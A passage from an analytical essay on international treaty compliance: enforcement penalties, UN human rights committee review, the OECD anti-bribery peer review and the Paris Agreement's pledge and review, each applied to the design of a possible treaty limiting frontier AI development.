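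Poirier and Hoffman's broader review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, supports the same conclusion as the trade case. They report that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. But trade treaties can also rely on complaints from exporters, so penalties may explain only part of their success.

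### What threats cannot do

A demanding treaty also takes more laws, money and staff than an easy one, so it can fail even if nobody wants to cheat. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) gives the example of Finland, which joined the European Union in 1995. The Åland Islands, a part of Finland with its own law-making powers, were slow to put EU rules into effect, which led to many legal proceedings against the Finnish government. The number fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999, once Finland found a way to deal with the problem. A larger penalty would not have given the Finnish government the power to make those laws for Åland.

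Downs replies that capacity is partly a choice. Politicians often find the staff to supervise a programme once a scandal has angered voters. Ambiguity can be a choice too. Negotiators may leave a rule vague because they could not agree on it, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse not complying. Helping a state that has fallen short may also teach others that they need not hurry to comply. If a ministry has nobody who can test an AI system, the country may lack engineers, or its government may have chosen not to hire any.

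Threats might also discourage states from joining. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined this in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, while those offering assistance or procedures for settling disputes attracted more. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, which counts against the worry that penalties keep states out. But the data include only concluded treaties, so they miss any case in which a proposed penalty ended the talks.

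A pollution treaty may do some good with several countries absent, but a limit on frontier AI could fail if one leading developer stayed out. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggest that a smaller group of states might set stricter rules and enforce them. That could work for AI only if the group included every state able to take the lead in developing it.

Governments may also keep penalties low on purpose. In trade, leaders know that a recession could force them to protect a powerful industry, but they cannot predict when. They therefore prefer penalties high enough to stop routine cheating but low enough to let them breach the rules in an emergency. A government that fears a sudden AI breakthrough elsewhere might want the same freedom. An occasional trade breach usually does only temporary damage, but a single breach of an AI treaty could defeat the agreement if it gave one country an irreversible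 lead.

### Reputation and domestic pressure

The tariff inequality can hold without a court or a fine. Downs defines enforcement as any expected consequence that offsets the gain from cheating, including a damaged reputation, exclusion from other agreements or the loss of a promised loan. A committee with no power to punish can therefore be part of an enforcement system if other states act on its findings. Under this definition, much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about whether those consequences are large enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom point to the title of Fred Iklé's 1961 article, "After Detection – What?", and argue that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

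It is hard to tell how often such consequences work. Managerial writers note that states rarely punish each other for breaking treaties. Downs answers that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so punishment would also be rare if deterrence worked. Its rarity therefore does not show whether deterrence works.

A damaged reputation harms a state if others then refuse to make agreements with it or demand stricter terms. How much harm it does depends on how much the state needs those agreements, and on whether others think a breach in one field predicts breaches in another. A small country that wants foreign companies to build data centres may have a lot to lose. A leading AI power may lose less, because other countries want its technology and will keep dealing with it. Concern for reputation may therefore have the least effect on the states whose restraint matters most.

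Pressure can also come from inside a country. People and companies in the European Union can use EU law against their own governments in national courts and, since a ruling in 1991, can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach. Tallberg notes that governments find it very difficult to disregard their own courts. Similar lawsuits could help enforce an AI treaty if a public agency's system wrongly refused people benefits and national law let them sue. But people are unlikely to sue over a secret training run. Domestic pressure can also encourage governments to break a treaty. According to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the most conspicuous cause of GATT breaches was domestic interest groups' demand for trade protection.

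### Combining help and threats

Tallberg argues that help and threats work best together. The European Union uses them in sequence. It first helps members comply and clarifies the rules, then monitors what they do. If the European Commission, the EU's executive body, suspects a breach, it discusses the matter informally with the government before starting a legal case. Financial penalties come last. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission opened more than 15,000 formal cases against the twelve longest-standing members. Only 38 per cent reached the second formal stage, and 11 per cent went to the European Court of Justice.

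These figures alone do not show what made governments give way. Some cases were probably misunderstandings that a conversation could settle, and in others the government may have feared losing in court. The introduction of financial penalties in 1993 gives clearer evidence. Before then, the court could rule against a government but could not fine it for ignoring the ruling, and the number of ignored rulings kept growing. One dispute with France was settled fifteen years after it began and eleven years after the judgment. The new power helped to clear such cases. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed daily penalties of between 6,000 and 264,000 euros in 21 cases, but the court had to impose one only once, over waste dumping in Crete.

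The Commission aimed to set penalties high enough to cancel any economic advantage from the breach, as the tariff model requires. When penalties are weaker, as at the WTO, a state may prefer the penalty to compliance. After losing a dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef, the European Union kept the ban and accepted that the other side could retaliate.

The European arrangement would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. The Commission can bring cases itself, while governments usually hesitate to accuse each other because they fear retaliation. EU members also have a common market and a court whose authority they already accept. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, concludes that deeper environmental duties need strong enforcement, which will work only if states see it as legitimate. This partly answers Chayes and Chayes's objection that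 sanctions are tools of powerful states, because a penalty that every member accepted in advance is easier to defend than one that a great power devises after a dispute.

### Which AI duties are deep

Some treaty duties on AI, such as using a common format for accident reports, would give states almost no reason to cheat. Downs puts rules for notifying other countries of nuclear accidents in this category and considers penalties irrelevant to them. A duty to publish a national AI strategy would also require little change from any government that already has one.

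How deep a duty is also depends on the state. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires little change from the European Union but could require a large change from a country with no AI law. The link between depth and punishment holds only where cheating brings an advantage, and such a country would gain little over its rivals by failing to assess the software in its welfare offices. The main obstacles would probably be a lack of staff and money, and the low priority given to the work.

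A duty to make developers report serious accidents falls in between. It imposes costs on domestic companies, and a government that ignores it might attract business from stricter countries. That advantage is limited, so public criticism could be enough to offset it. A ban on training models above a certain size is much deeper for a country that would otherwise train them. Cheating could bring military or economic power, and a rival might find out too late to respond.

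A limit can also become more demanding over time. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used to train any one model at eight times the largest amount used so far. If that amount would otherwise double every six months, the cap would not restrain anyone for the first 18 months. Governments would have a reason to cheat only after that, so until then every party would comply, with or without review or penalties.

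## Expert committees that question governments in public

When a government tortures prisoners, the other parties to the Convention against Torture lose little, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own prisoners in reply. Countries therefore cannot enforce a human rights treaty as they can a tariff agreement, by threatening to stop cooperating with a cheat. The UN committees that oversee these treaties have no money to withhold, so any change they bring about has to come mostly from questions and publicity, although aid donors and trading partners may also read their findings.

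### From a question in Geneva to pressure at home

States elect between ten and 23 independent experts to each committee. Most commentators agree that the committees' recommendations are not legally binding, as Creamer and Simmons noted in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015). A recommendation therefore has little effect unless someone within the country uses it.

Suppose police in one country question suspects for two days without a lawyer. In its self-report, the government quotes the law that guarantees a lawyer but leaves out what happens in police stations. A local lawyers' association sends the committee forty cases in which the police ignored the law. A committee member asks the government's delegation about these cases, and a justice ministry official has to answer in public. The committee then recommends that police record when each suspect first sees a lawyer.

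So far, nothing has changed for the suspects. But a newspaper reports the official's answer, an opposition legislator asks the minister when the recording will start, and the association quotes the recommendation in court. The minister now faces pressure from people who can turn voters against the government or win a case against it. They already knew about the abuse, but the committee has given them an official answer to quote and a precise demand to make.

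Creamer and Simmons call this route domestic mobilisation and describe three others. Officials who prepare reports and defend them may come to accept the treaty's standards. A ministry can discover where its system is failing by collecting the information. The committees' findings gradually build up interpretations of the treaty that lawyers and judges can use. Learning of this kind fits the managerial account. Mobilisation is closer to enforcement in Downs's broad sense, because voters and courts impose consequences that the committee cannot.

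In 2023 the committees received 97 reports from states and 1,281 documents from UN agencies, national human rights institutions and civil society, according to the United Nations' *Respect par les États parties de leurs obligations* (2024). That is about 13 outside documents for every state report, and committee members have few other ways to check what a government tells them.

### Which governments report, and how candidly

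States have more reason to hide torture than most subjects of review, since it takes place in prisons and police stations and often involves national security. The Convention against Torture had the worst reporting record of the four specialised human rights treaties that Creamer and Simmons compared. They found that a government was more likely to report if its neighbours did, and if it had a national human rights institution (an official body that monitors rights). New democracies were less likely to report than more stable regimes, but their reports were more candid.

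Creamer and Simmons scored candour by how openly a report admitted problems and how well it answered the committee's earlier concerns. They did not measure its accuracy. On this scale, a government that admits to beatings in its prisons scores higher than one that denies them, even if both treat prisoners equally badly.

Punctual reporting is an even worse guide to how a state behaves, because a repressive government with competent diplomats can meet every deadline. At the end of 2023, Belarus, Russia and Turkmenistan had no overdue reports under any UN human rights treaty, while Denmark and Germany each had one.

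Neighbours' influence on whether a government reports helps researchers measure the effect of review. A government that reports because a neighbour did may not have been planning any reforms, so a later improvement is easier to credit to the review. The comparison is imperfect because neighbouring countries often become more democratic at about the same time.

### Whether review reduces torture

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Simmons and Creamer (2019) tested whether review under the convention reduces torture. Using data on the reports that states sent to the Committee against Torture, they found that the review process was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. They argue that review gives people inside the country information they can use to press for better compliance.

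The effect of review is hard to separate from the effect of a country's human rights institution. A country with such an institution is more likely to report and may also treat prisoners better for reasons other than review, so simply comparing countries that report with those that don't would overstate the effect of review. Researchers usually address this by comparing only countries that all have an institution or all lack one. But a country may have set up its institution because a committee recommended it, in which case this method would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

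A marginal structural model is one statistical method for dealing with this problem. It estimates how likely each state was to undergo review, given its history, and gives more weight to states that did what was unlikely. For example, eight of ten states with an institution might undergo review, compared with two of ten states without one. Each state's weight is one divided by the probability of what it did.

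| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution** | 8 states × 1.25 = 10 | 2 states × 5 = 10 |
| **No institution** | 2 states × 5 = 10 | 8 states × 1.25 = 10 |

After weighting, states with an institution make up half of each column, so institutions can no longer explain a difference between the columns. The model repeats this step over time and for many characteristics at once.

Weighting can only adjust for characteristics that researchers have measured. Suppose that, after weighting, reviewed states still score 2 points higher than the others on a 100-point scale of protection from torture. Some governments may have a justice minister who is determined to stop torture and who also makes sure that the state submits its reports. If such a minister raises the score by 5 points, and is in office in 50 per cent of the reviewed states but only 10 per cent of the others, the minister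 alone would produce a difference of 5 × 0.4, or 2 points, which would account for the whole result. If the minister raised the score by only 2.5 points, half the result would remain. A very large imbalance is less likely, because it would have to exist between states that are similar on everything in the model.

Simmons and Creamer's evidence on outside groups' reports, press coverage and legislative activity makes the claim that review has an effect more believable than the statistics alone would, but it cannot show how large the effect is.

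### Allies at home

The pattern extends beyond torture. *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) found that self-reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights. The study examined cumulative effects, and domestic mobilisation probably does depend on repeated reviews. Campaigners take time to learn how the process works, and a committee can't confront a government with a broken promise until the government has made one. Creamer and Simmons trace the committee's influence through civil society organisations, the domestic media and parliaments, which debated its recommendations and put some into practice. Both studies rely on states' reporting records, so a hidden difference between governments that are willing to report and those that aren't could have affected both results.

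Jasper Krommendijk's case studies of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland examined what happened to individual recommendations and found effects mainly where domestic groups or politicians took them up. Campaigners in these countries can organise freely and the governments already respect most rights, so the findings are weak evidence about countries where abuse is common.

Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, looked at repressive governments instead. Besides reviewing reports, the Human Rights Committee rules on complaints from individuals in states that allow them. These rulings are not legally binding. Schoner found that governments committed fewer of the most severe physical abuses immediately after the committee ruled against them. The improvement did not last, and it came from cases in which a civil society organisation had represented the victim. Filing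 a complaint had no such effect, and neither did a ruling that the government had done nothing wrong.

The timing makes this fairly good evidence. The committee takes about four years on average to decide a complaint, so its ruling is unlikely to coincide with a reform the government was already planning. The comparison with rulings in the government's favour is weaker because there are few of them. At its session in June and July 2025, the committee decided 26 complaints on their merits and found violations in 25, according to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee*. Campaign groups may also choose the strongest cases, or work mostly in countries whose governments are more sensitive to criticism.

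Outside pressure may matter too. In earlier work, Schoner found that dependence on trade with the European Union helped explain why some repressive states allowed complaints at all. A government worried about European customers may respond to a ruling because of them as well as its own citizens.

### Missing reports and cancelled sessions

A government can avoid much of this pressure by not reporting. In June 2011, 30 of the 147 parties to the Convention against Torture had never submitted a first report, and Somalia's was twenty years late. Creamer and Simmons also counted 122 parties with one to five later reports overdue, including some the committee had allowed to report late. Committees sometimes review a state without its report, but campaigners then have no government report to challenge.

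In 2023, the number of states with no overdue reports under any of the UN human rights treaties rose from 37 to 54. But 83 states still owed a total of 208 first reports, including seven each from Belize, Grenada and Guinea-Bissau. Small or poor countries like these are at least as likely to fall behind because they lack staff as because they want to hide something.

The system had come to depend on many governments breaking its rules, because the committees could not have coped if every state had reported on time. At the end of 2023, 483 reports were overdue, about five years' worth at that year's rate of 97.

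The UN treaty body system has lost much of its capacity. In 2025, a 40 per cent cut in meeting time led to roughly 30 per cent fewer state reviews, according to a statement by 185 organisations in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). In 2026, the UN again cancelled about 40 per cent of meeting time, which postponed 51 state reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that the Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year running. Clearing the backlog of state reports would now take almost four years, up from two in 2023.

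Governments have done little to fix this. The UN General Assembly changed a budget rule in June 2026 to ease the cash shortage, but severe funding problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). That November, a draft resolution on the committees repeated promises from two years earlier and contained no new measures.

The delays are especially damaging if review works through repetition. The committees' chairs warned that the interval between reviews could reach 14 years. A state reviewed every four years has its fifth review 16 years after its first. With 14-year intervals, the gap would be 56 years, and few of the campaigners, journalists or officials from the first review would still be working.

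### Questioning governments about AI

The human rights model carries over best to AI systems that public agencies use on their country's own citizens. If a welfare agency's software wrongly stops people's payments, the victims live in the country, can vote, and may find a lawyer or journalist to help them. A committee could ask the agency how often officials overrule the software, and a legislator could repeat the question at home if the answer was evasive. Victims might not know that software was involved, so campaigners would first need a public list of the systems in use.

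Campaigners are likely to have much less evidence of a secret programme to train a powerful AI model than of a secret prison. A prison has former inmates, whose families may start asking questions before anyone in government talks. A training run may harm nobody until long after it is finished. The nearest equivalent to a former inmate would be an engineer who reports what their employer is doing, and one engineer is easier to identify and punish than hundreds of families.

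Outside groups would also struggle to produce the evidence. A doctor can examine a former prisoner's injuries without the government's permission, but a group that wants to test an unreleased model needs access from its developer. The committee would need technical staff to judge whether the results were meaningful. It would have to avoid penalising countries for reporting candidly, because a country that reports fifty AI accidents may simply have a better reporting system than one that reports none.

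The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The prohibition on torture stays the same from one review to the next, but an AI committee on a four-year cycle could end up questioning officials about systems they had already replaced. Yearly written questions would help only if legislators and campaigners had time to act on the answers.

The largest gap concerns the leading AI powers. China's government controls the press and restricts independent campaign groups, so few people there could openly take up a critical finding. The brief improvements that Schoner found give little reason to expect similar results in these countries, because they depended on civil society organisations and on governments that had agreed to accept complaints. Neither China nor the United States lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee.

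The United States has a free press, active courts and a legislature that can question officials. At the end of 2023 it had no overdue reports under the human rights treaties it had joined, while China had two. But a government can stop cooperating. According to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026), the United States refused in November 2026 to take part in its Universal Periodic Review, a separate UN process in which governments review one another. American voters might also side with their government if a committee criticised it for building AI faster than a treaty allowed, especially if they thought China was doing the same.

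An AI committee would also need money, and some of it would probably come from the states it had to question. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the UN's shortage of money on the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. If the committee relied on the UN's budget, either country could delay its own review by paying late.

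## Governments that review one another

In peer review, the criticism comes from other governments, some of which the reviewed country needs as allies or trading partners. Ignoring it may therefore have worse consequences than ignoring an expert committee would, since that offends no other country. The same relationships also give governments reasons to keep quiet about each other's failings.

### The Universal Periodic Review

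UN members created the Universal Periodic Review in 2007 as part of the new Human Rights Council. It covers all the human rights obligations a country has accepted, whereas an expert committee deals with one treaty. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, describes a four-year cycle in which a government reports on itself, UN staff add information from inside and outside the UN, and other governments make recommendations at a session in Geneva. The government decides which recommendations to accept, and at the next review it has to explain what it has done about them.

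In the peer review, each recommendation carries the name of the country that made it, whereas an expert committee adopts its recommendations jointly. Accepting a peer recommendation therefore amounts to a political promise to a particular country. One of Carraro's interviewees thought that naming the country made recommendations harder to reject, because "it is Germany, it is the USA".

Carraro compared the two kinds of review through 40 interviews and an online survey of diplomats and committee members who took part in them. Most respondents thought the peer review put a lot of pressure on governments, while most thought the expert committees created only some public pressure or none. About three-quarters thought the committees gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a country's situation, compared with half for the peer review. One interviewee predicted that someone who read the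 peer review's reports on Finland and China with the names removed would misjudge which country respects human rights more, but would judge correctly from the committees' findings.

Diplomatic relations explain much of this inaccuracy. Interviewees said that governments avoided harsh criticism to protect those relations, and that some recommendations had political motives. From the first session to May 2016, governments made 46,584 recommendations, of which only 34 per cent asked for a specific action. The rest asked countries to do something minor or general, to consider a step, or to continue what they were already doing. A vague recommendation may reflect favouritism, or the diplomat may know little about the country under review. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten provide more direct evidence of favouritism. They found that strategic partners criticised each other less, even though governments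 were more receptive to criticism from a partner.

Carraro measured opinions about the reviews, not whether governments complied, and participants may overrate their own work. About 77 per cent of committee members thought their committee's recommendations were largely or completely feasible, compared with 53 per cent of the diplomats who dealt with them. Diplomats could also overrate the pressure they put on each other. North Korea accepted no recommendations in its first review and over a hundred in its second. One interviewee called this "huge progress", although accepting a recommendation demands little of a government.

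Another weakness is that a country can block its own review by staying away, as the United States did. It missed its review in November 2025, and the Council rescheduled it for November 2026. *United States First to Reject UN Human Rights Review* (Valdez, 2026) reports that when the delegation stayed away again, the Council had to cancel the session because the review cannot proceed without the country concerned. Amnesty International USA (2026) called the United States the first country to avoid every stage of the process. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026) quoted a State Department spokesperson who dismissed the Council as an "irredeemable body".

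Peer pressure has little effect on a government that does not want its peers' approval. The procedure makes this worse because a country can stop its review by not attending. An expert committee, by contrast, can examine an absent state using other evidence.

### Reviewing whether governments prosecute

Governments have a stronger reason to watch each other when one country's failure costs another country money. A company that bribes a foreign minister may win a contract that an honest competitor would otherwise have won. In 1977, the United States banned its companies from paying such bribes, and they complained that foreign rivals had an unfair advantage. Twenty years later, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on the Anti-Bribery Convention. The convention now has 46 parties, and each must make it a crime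 for its companies to bribe foreign officials, wherever the bribe takes place.

Officials from these countries review one another in the OECD Working Group on Bribery. In Phase 1, they checked the wording of each country's laws, and in Phase 2, from 2002, they checked whether countries were applying those laws properly. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, they examined whether governments were investigating and punishing companies. Reviewers visited each country, questioned officials and examined individual cases. They criticised Australia, for example, because only one of 28 referrals to its federal police had led to prosecutions.

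The Working Group publishes its reports, and the reviewed country cannot block them because the group adopts them by "consensus minus one". If a country makes too little progress, the group can repeat the evaluation, send a mission to meet the country's ministers or issue a critical press statement, but it cannot fine anyone. It did once threaten to blacklist British companies, which goes beyond questioning and publicity. The United Kingdom then passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010, but a corruption scandal had also added to the pressure, so review alone does not explain the law.

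Enforcement increased after Phase 3 began. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, count 259 foreign-bribery cases that the convention's parties brought between 2005 and 2009, and 641 in the next five years. But a few countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland, accounted for most of the enforcement.

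In a 2015 survey with 74 respondents, 76 per cent thought the group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and about 90 per cent of the delegates felt under pressure to act on its recommendations. Yet when the group had 44 members, 21 had never concluded a foreign-bribery case. Interviews with delegates suggest one reason. An official from the justice ministry has to face the other countries at the next meeting in Paris, but the finance ministry colleagues who may control the money for investigations do not. The countries under review could likewise have changed little despite the high scores for pressure in Carraro's survey.

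### Asking companies about bribes

Prosecutions are evidence of government enforcement, but the convention is meant to change how companies behave. Asking companies directly whether they pay bribes works badly, because a stricter law makes them less willing to admit it. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) reports this problem in surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. After Phase 3 began, the share of companies from signatory countries that refused to answer a standard question about bribery rose from 26 to 33 per cent. If the companies that bribed were the ones that stopped answering, bribery would appear to fall even if it hadn't.

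Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. They randomly divided the companies into two groups and asked each company how many activities on a list it had used to speed up its registration in Vietnam. One group's list had three harmless activities, such as following the procedure on a website or hiring a local law firm. The other group's list also included paying an "informal charge", meaning a bribe. Each company gave only a total, so the researchers could not tell whether a manager in the second group who answered "two" had hired a law firm and paid a bribe, or hired a law firm and used the website.

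Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference between their totals should come from the extra item. Companies with the short list reported an average of 1.629 activities, and those with the long list reported 1.882. The difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of companies had paid a bribe.

The surveys ran annually for seven years and reached about 10,000 foreign companies, 59 per cent of them from countries in the convention. The largest investors were Japan and South Korea among the signatories, and Taiwan, China and Singapore among the non-signatories. Jensen and Malesky compared companies that registered before Phase 3 began with those that registered afterwards.

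| Companies' home country | Paid a bribe at registration, before 2010 | From 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the convention | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Outside it | 21% | 27% | +6 points |

Bribery by companies from signatory countries fell by 14 percentage points relative to bribery by companies from other countries. After adjusting for the survey year and for companies' industry, size and other features, Jensen and Malesky put the relative fall at 19.3 points, which is often the headline result. More than half of that relative fall comes from increased bribery among companies outside the convention, so it does not mean that nearly 20 per cent of companies stopped paying bribes.

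### Why prosecution mattered

The actual decrease came from companies whose home governments enforced the law. Jensen and Malesky counted a country as enforcing if it had investigated or punished anyone for bribery abroad in the previous year. In their adjusted figures, bribery rose by 14.4 points among companies from outside the convention and fell by about 8 points among companies from enforcing countries, a difference of 22.5 points. It hardly changed among companies from signatory countries that did not enforce the law.

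Jensen and Malesky conclude that a damaged reputation was enough to stop companies from bribing more, but that only a real risk of punishment made them bribe less. But the estimates are imprecise. The two groups of signatories differ by less than 9 points, and each estimate has a margin of error of more than 15 points. The role of reputation is also uncertain. Japan and South Korea hardly prosecuted anyone, but their companies still had reason to fear prosecution because the United States often punished foreign companies for bribes paid abroad.

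The timing of the effect also points to enforcement. Crippa and colleagues found no discernible change in bribery after Phase 2, but did find one after Phase 3. The reviews seem to have done little to change companies' behaviour until reviewers went beyond how countries' laws worked on paper and began asking about investigations and punishments.

An experiment suggests why publicity matters too. In Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues' *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, 2,506 people in nine countries played an online game in which an investor could bribe a public servant. If the servant accepted, a third person lost 15 points. Some games included a monitor, who could give up 5 points to report the investor. A reported investor had a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 points. The monitor gained nothing by reporting, so a selfish monitor would never report.

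Even so, having a monitor made investors about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe. Investors who expected a report were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and this expectation accounted for the monitor's whole effect. Investors thought German monitors were the most likely to report, but German monitors reported no more often than American ones. The participants were 23 on average and played for small sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to company boards. But prosecutions can deter a company only if it expects them, and reviewers help create that expectation when they publish cases.

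The expectation can also disappear quickly. In February 2025, according to the University of Strathclyde's *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?*, President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the American law, arguing that it put US companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors in the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland announced a joint taskforce the next month. But in 231 of the 1,445 cross-border bribery cases in Crippa and colleagues' data, the United States had been the first to act even though neither the company's headquarters nor the bribe was there. No other outside country had been first in nearly as many cases.

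### How bribery moved to other companies

Jensen and Malesky were surprised that bribery rose among companies outside the convention. In *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), Chapman, Jensen and colleagues explain the rise with a formal model of "regulatory leakage", in which the convention makes bribery riskier for companies from member countries and therefore more rewarding for their competitors.

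Suppose three companies are each thinking of bribing an official to win a contract worth 100, and a bribe costs 40 whether or not it succeeds. If all three pay, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so a bribe is worth 33 on average. Because that is less than it costs, a company that expects both rivals to pay will not bribe. If one rival's home country then starts prosecuting and that rival stops bribing, the chance of winning rises to one in two and a bribe is worth 50. A company outside the convention that had stayed honest now has a reason to pay. In Chapman and colleagues' model, this temptation is strongest for unproductive companies, which have little hope of winning a fair competition.

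The model also predicts that companies from member countries will hide bribes by paying through intermediaries, and Chapman and colleagues found evidence of this in Vietnam. That weakens the earlier result, because Jensen and Malesky's list counted hiring a local law or consulting firm as harmless. If a company switched from bribing officials directly to bribing them through a consultant, the experiment would have recorded an improvement.

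Leakage also complicates the comparison between the two groups of companies. Jensen and Malesky used companies outside the convention to estimate what companies inside it would have done without Phase 3. If Phase 3 led the outside companies to bribe more, the relative fall of 19.3 points includes that increase and exaggerates the convention's success.

To test for leakage worldwide, Crippa and colleagues collected cases of alleged bribery from 2000 to 2019. They excluded cases that first came to light in the company's home country, because otherwise a government that prosecuted more would seem to have more corrupt companies. They sorted pairs of home and host countries into three groups by how strongly companies under Phase 3 competed in the host country with companies that were not.

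Where competition was weakest, Phase 3 reduced bribery cases by about the average number for such a pair. Crippa and colleagues assume that this drop was entirely due to compliance, and that compliance was the same in the other groups. On that assumption, for every ten cases that companies under Phase 3 gave up, their competitors added about four where competition was moderate and nineteen where it was strongest. If the three groups were equal in size, competitors would have offset roughly three-quarters of the total reduction. The true figure would be smaller if companies under Phase 3 cut their bribery most where competition was strongest. Still, a reviewer who looked only at member countries would have missed much of the convention's effect.

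### AI companies and countries outside a treaty

A treaty on AI would often work in two steps, like the bribery convention. Governments would promise to regulate AI developers, and the developers would then have to change what they do. If a treaty required safety tests before a company released a powerful model, reviewers would need to ask how many developers the regulator had inspected, which tests were missing and what happened next. Reviewers should also publish individual cases where they can, since companies may not notice secret enforcement.

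A list experiment could help researchers find out whether AI companies follow the rules. Vietnam has thousands of foreign companies to survey, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so researchers would have to survey employees instead. They could give several hundred engineers a list of events and ask how many had happened in their team during the past year. Half of the lists would include "released a model before finishing the required tests". The answers would not identify which engineers or companies had broken the rules, but they could show whether the practice was common.

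Some AI rules are unlikely to cause much leakage. A rule on how a welfare agency uses software will not push its work to another country, because the agency cannot move its claimants abroad. A company that trains models can more easily rent computing power in a country outside the treaty. Even if the company stays, it can lose customers to a competitor outside the treaty that skips the tests and releases its model sooner. Leading AI developers compete for many of the same customers around the world, so they are more like the group with the strongest competition in Crippa and colleagues' study.

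The consequences could also be worse than for bribery. When one company's bribe replaces another's, the harm stays about the same, but if a careful AI developer loses its lead to a careless one, the risk may rise for everyone, including people in the countries that joined the treaty. Members could reduce the problem by applying their rules to every company that sells AI in their markets, wherever it is based. This would give foreign developers who need those customers a reason to comply, but it would not affect a secret government project with nothing to sell.

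Peer review is also difficult for AI because few governments could question the two leading powers both knowledgeably and frankly. Many countries rely on American or Chinese technology, and their diplomats would have the same reasons to be gentle as in Geneva. The two powers know enough to question each other, but each could dismiss the other's criticism as an attempt to slow down a rival. The OECD's rule that the reviewed country cannot block a report would help, although a single loyal ally might still be able to block it. A treaty could also let the review go ahead when the country refuses to attend.

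## Public pledges and their review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely lets each government decide what it will do, whereas human rights treaties and the bribery convention specify what every member must do. Each government sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, reports on its progress, answers questions, and sets a new target five years later. Negotiators call this pledge and review, and they hoped governments would promise more each time as they saw others doing their part.

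Letting countries choose their own targets, rather than setting limits for them as the Montreal Protocol does, brought in large emitters that had refused fixed cuts. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons*, a paper applying lessons from climate treaties to drug resistance, describes the result as "soft reciprocity", in which some states act first and trust the rest to follow.

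### What the Agreement requires

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are mostly procedural. Every party must submit a pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution". Each party decides what to promise, and missing the target is not in itself a breach. Most parties must also report every two years. Independent experts check these reports, and other governments then question the country about its progress. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress.

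A 12-member compliance committee deals with countries that miss these steps. It can open a case if a country has not submitted its pledge or a required report, or has skipped the questioning. It needs the country's consent to take up serious and repeated faults in a report. It cannot rule that a pledge is too weak. It can write letters, hold consultations, recommend a plan and direct countries to sources of help. *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), an article by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), calls the committee "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

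### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea on 195 students in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them in a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid each player €0.05. If the pot ended with 50 chips or fewer, everyone in the group lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so putting all 100 chips in the pot eliminated the risk.

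If the pot already holds 50 chips and a player adds an expensive one, each member of the group gains €0.45 on average, €0.05 directly and €0.40 from the lower risk. The game is a prisoners' dilemma because the group gains €2.25 in total, but the player who gave up the chip gets back only €0.45 of the €1 it cost.

Players first proposed a group target, and the middle proposal became the target. They then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding, and all players could see what the others did. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payout.

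Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Contributions rose most when players expected grades at the end. Groups in that version gave about 69 chips on average, compared with 58 without review, which lowered the chance of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. But each version had only nine or ten groups, and a difference this large would appear about 11 per cent of the time even if review had no effect. In the other two versions, contributions were not clearly higher than without review.

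Review led players to propose higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and players who had pledged more or expected more from others gave more. Once Barrett and Dannenberg accounted for these steps, review had no further effect, so bad grades do not seem to have shamed players into giving more. A low pledge was a good sign that a player would give little, but players who pledged a lot varied in how much they gave.

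Players who gave almost nothing in the first stage also discouraged those who had been willing to cooperate, who then gave less in the second stage. In the six groups that ended with 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 players had given five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the eleven groups that reached 75.

### Adding penalties to pledges

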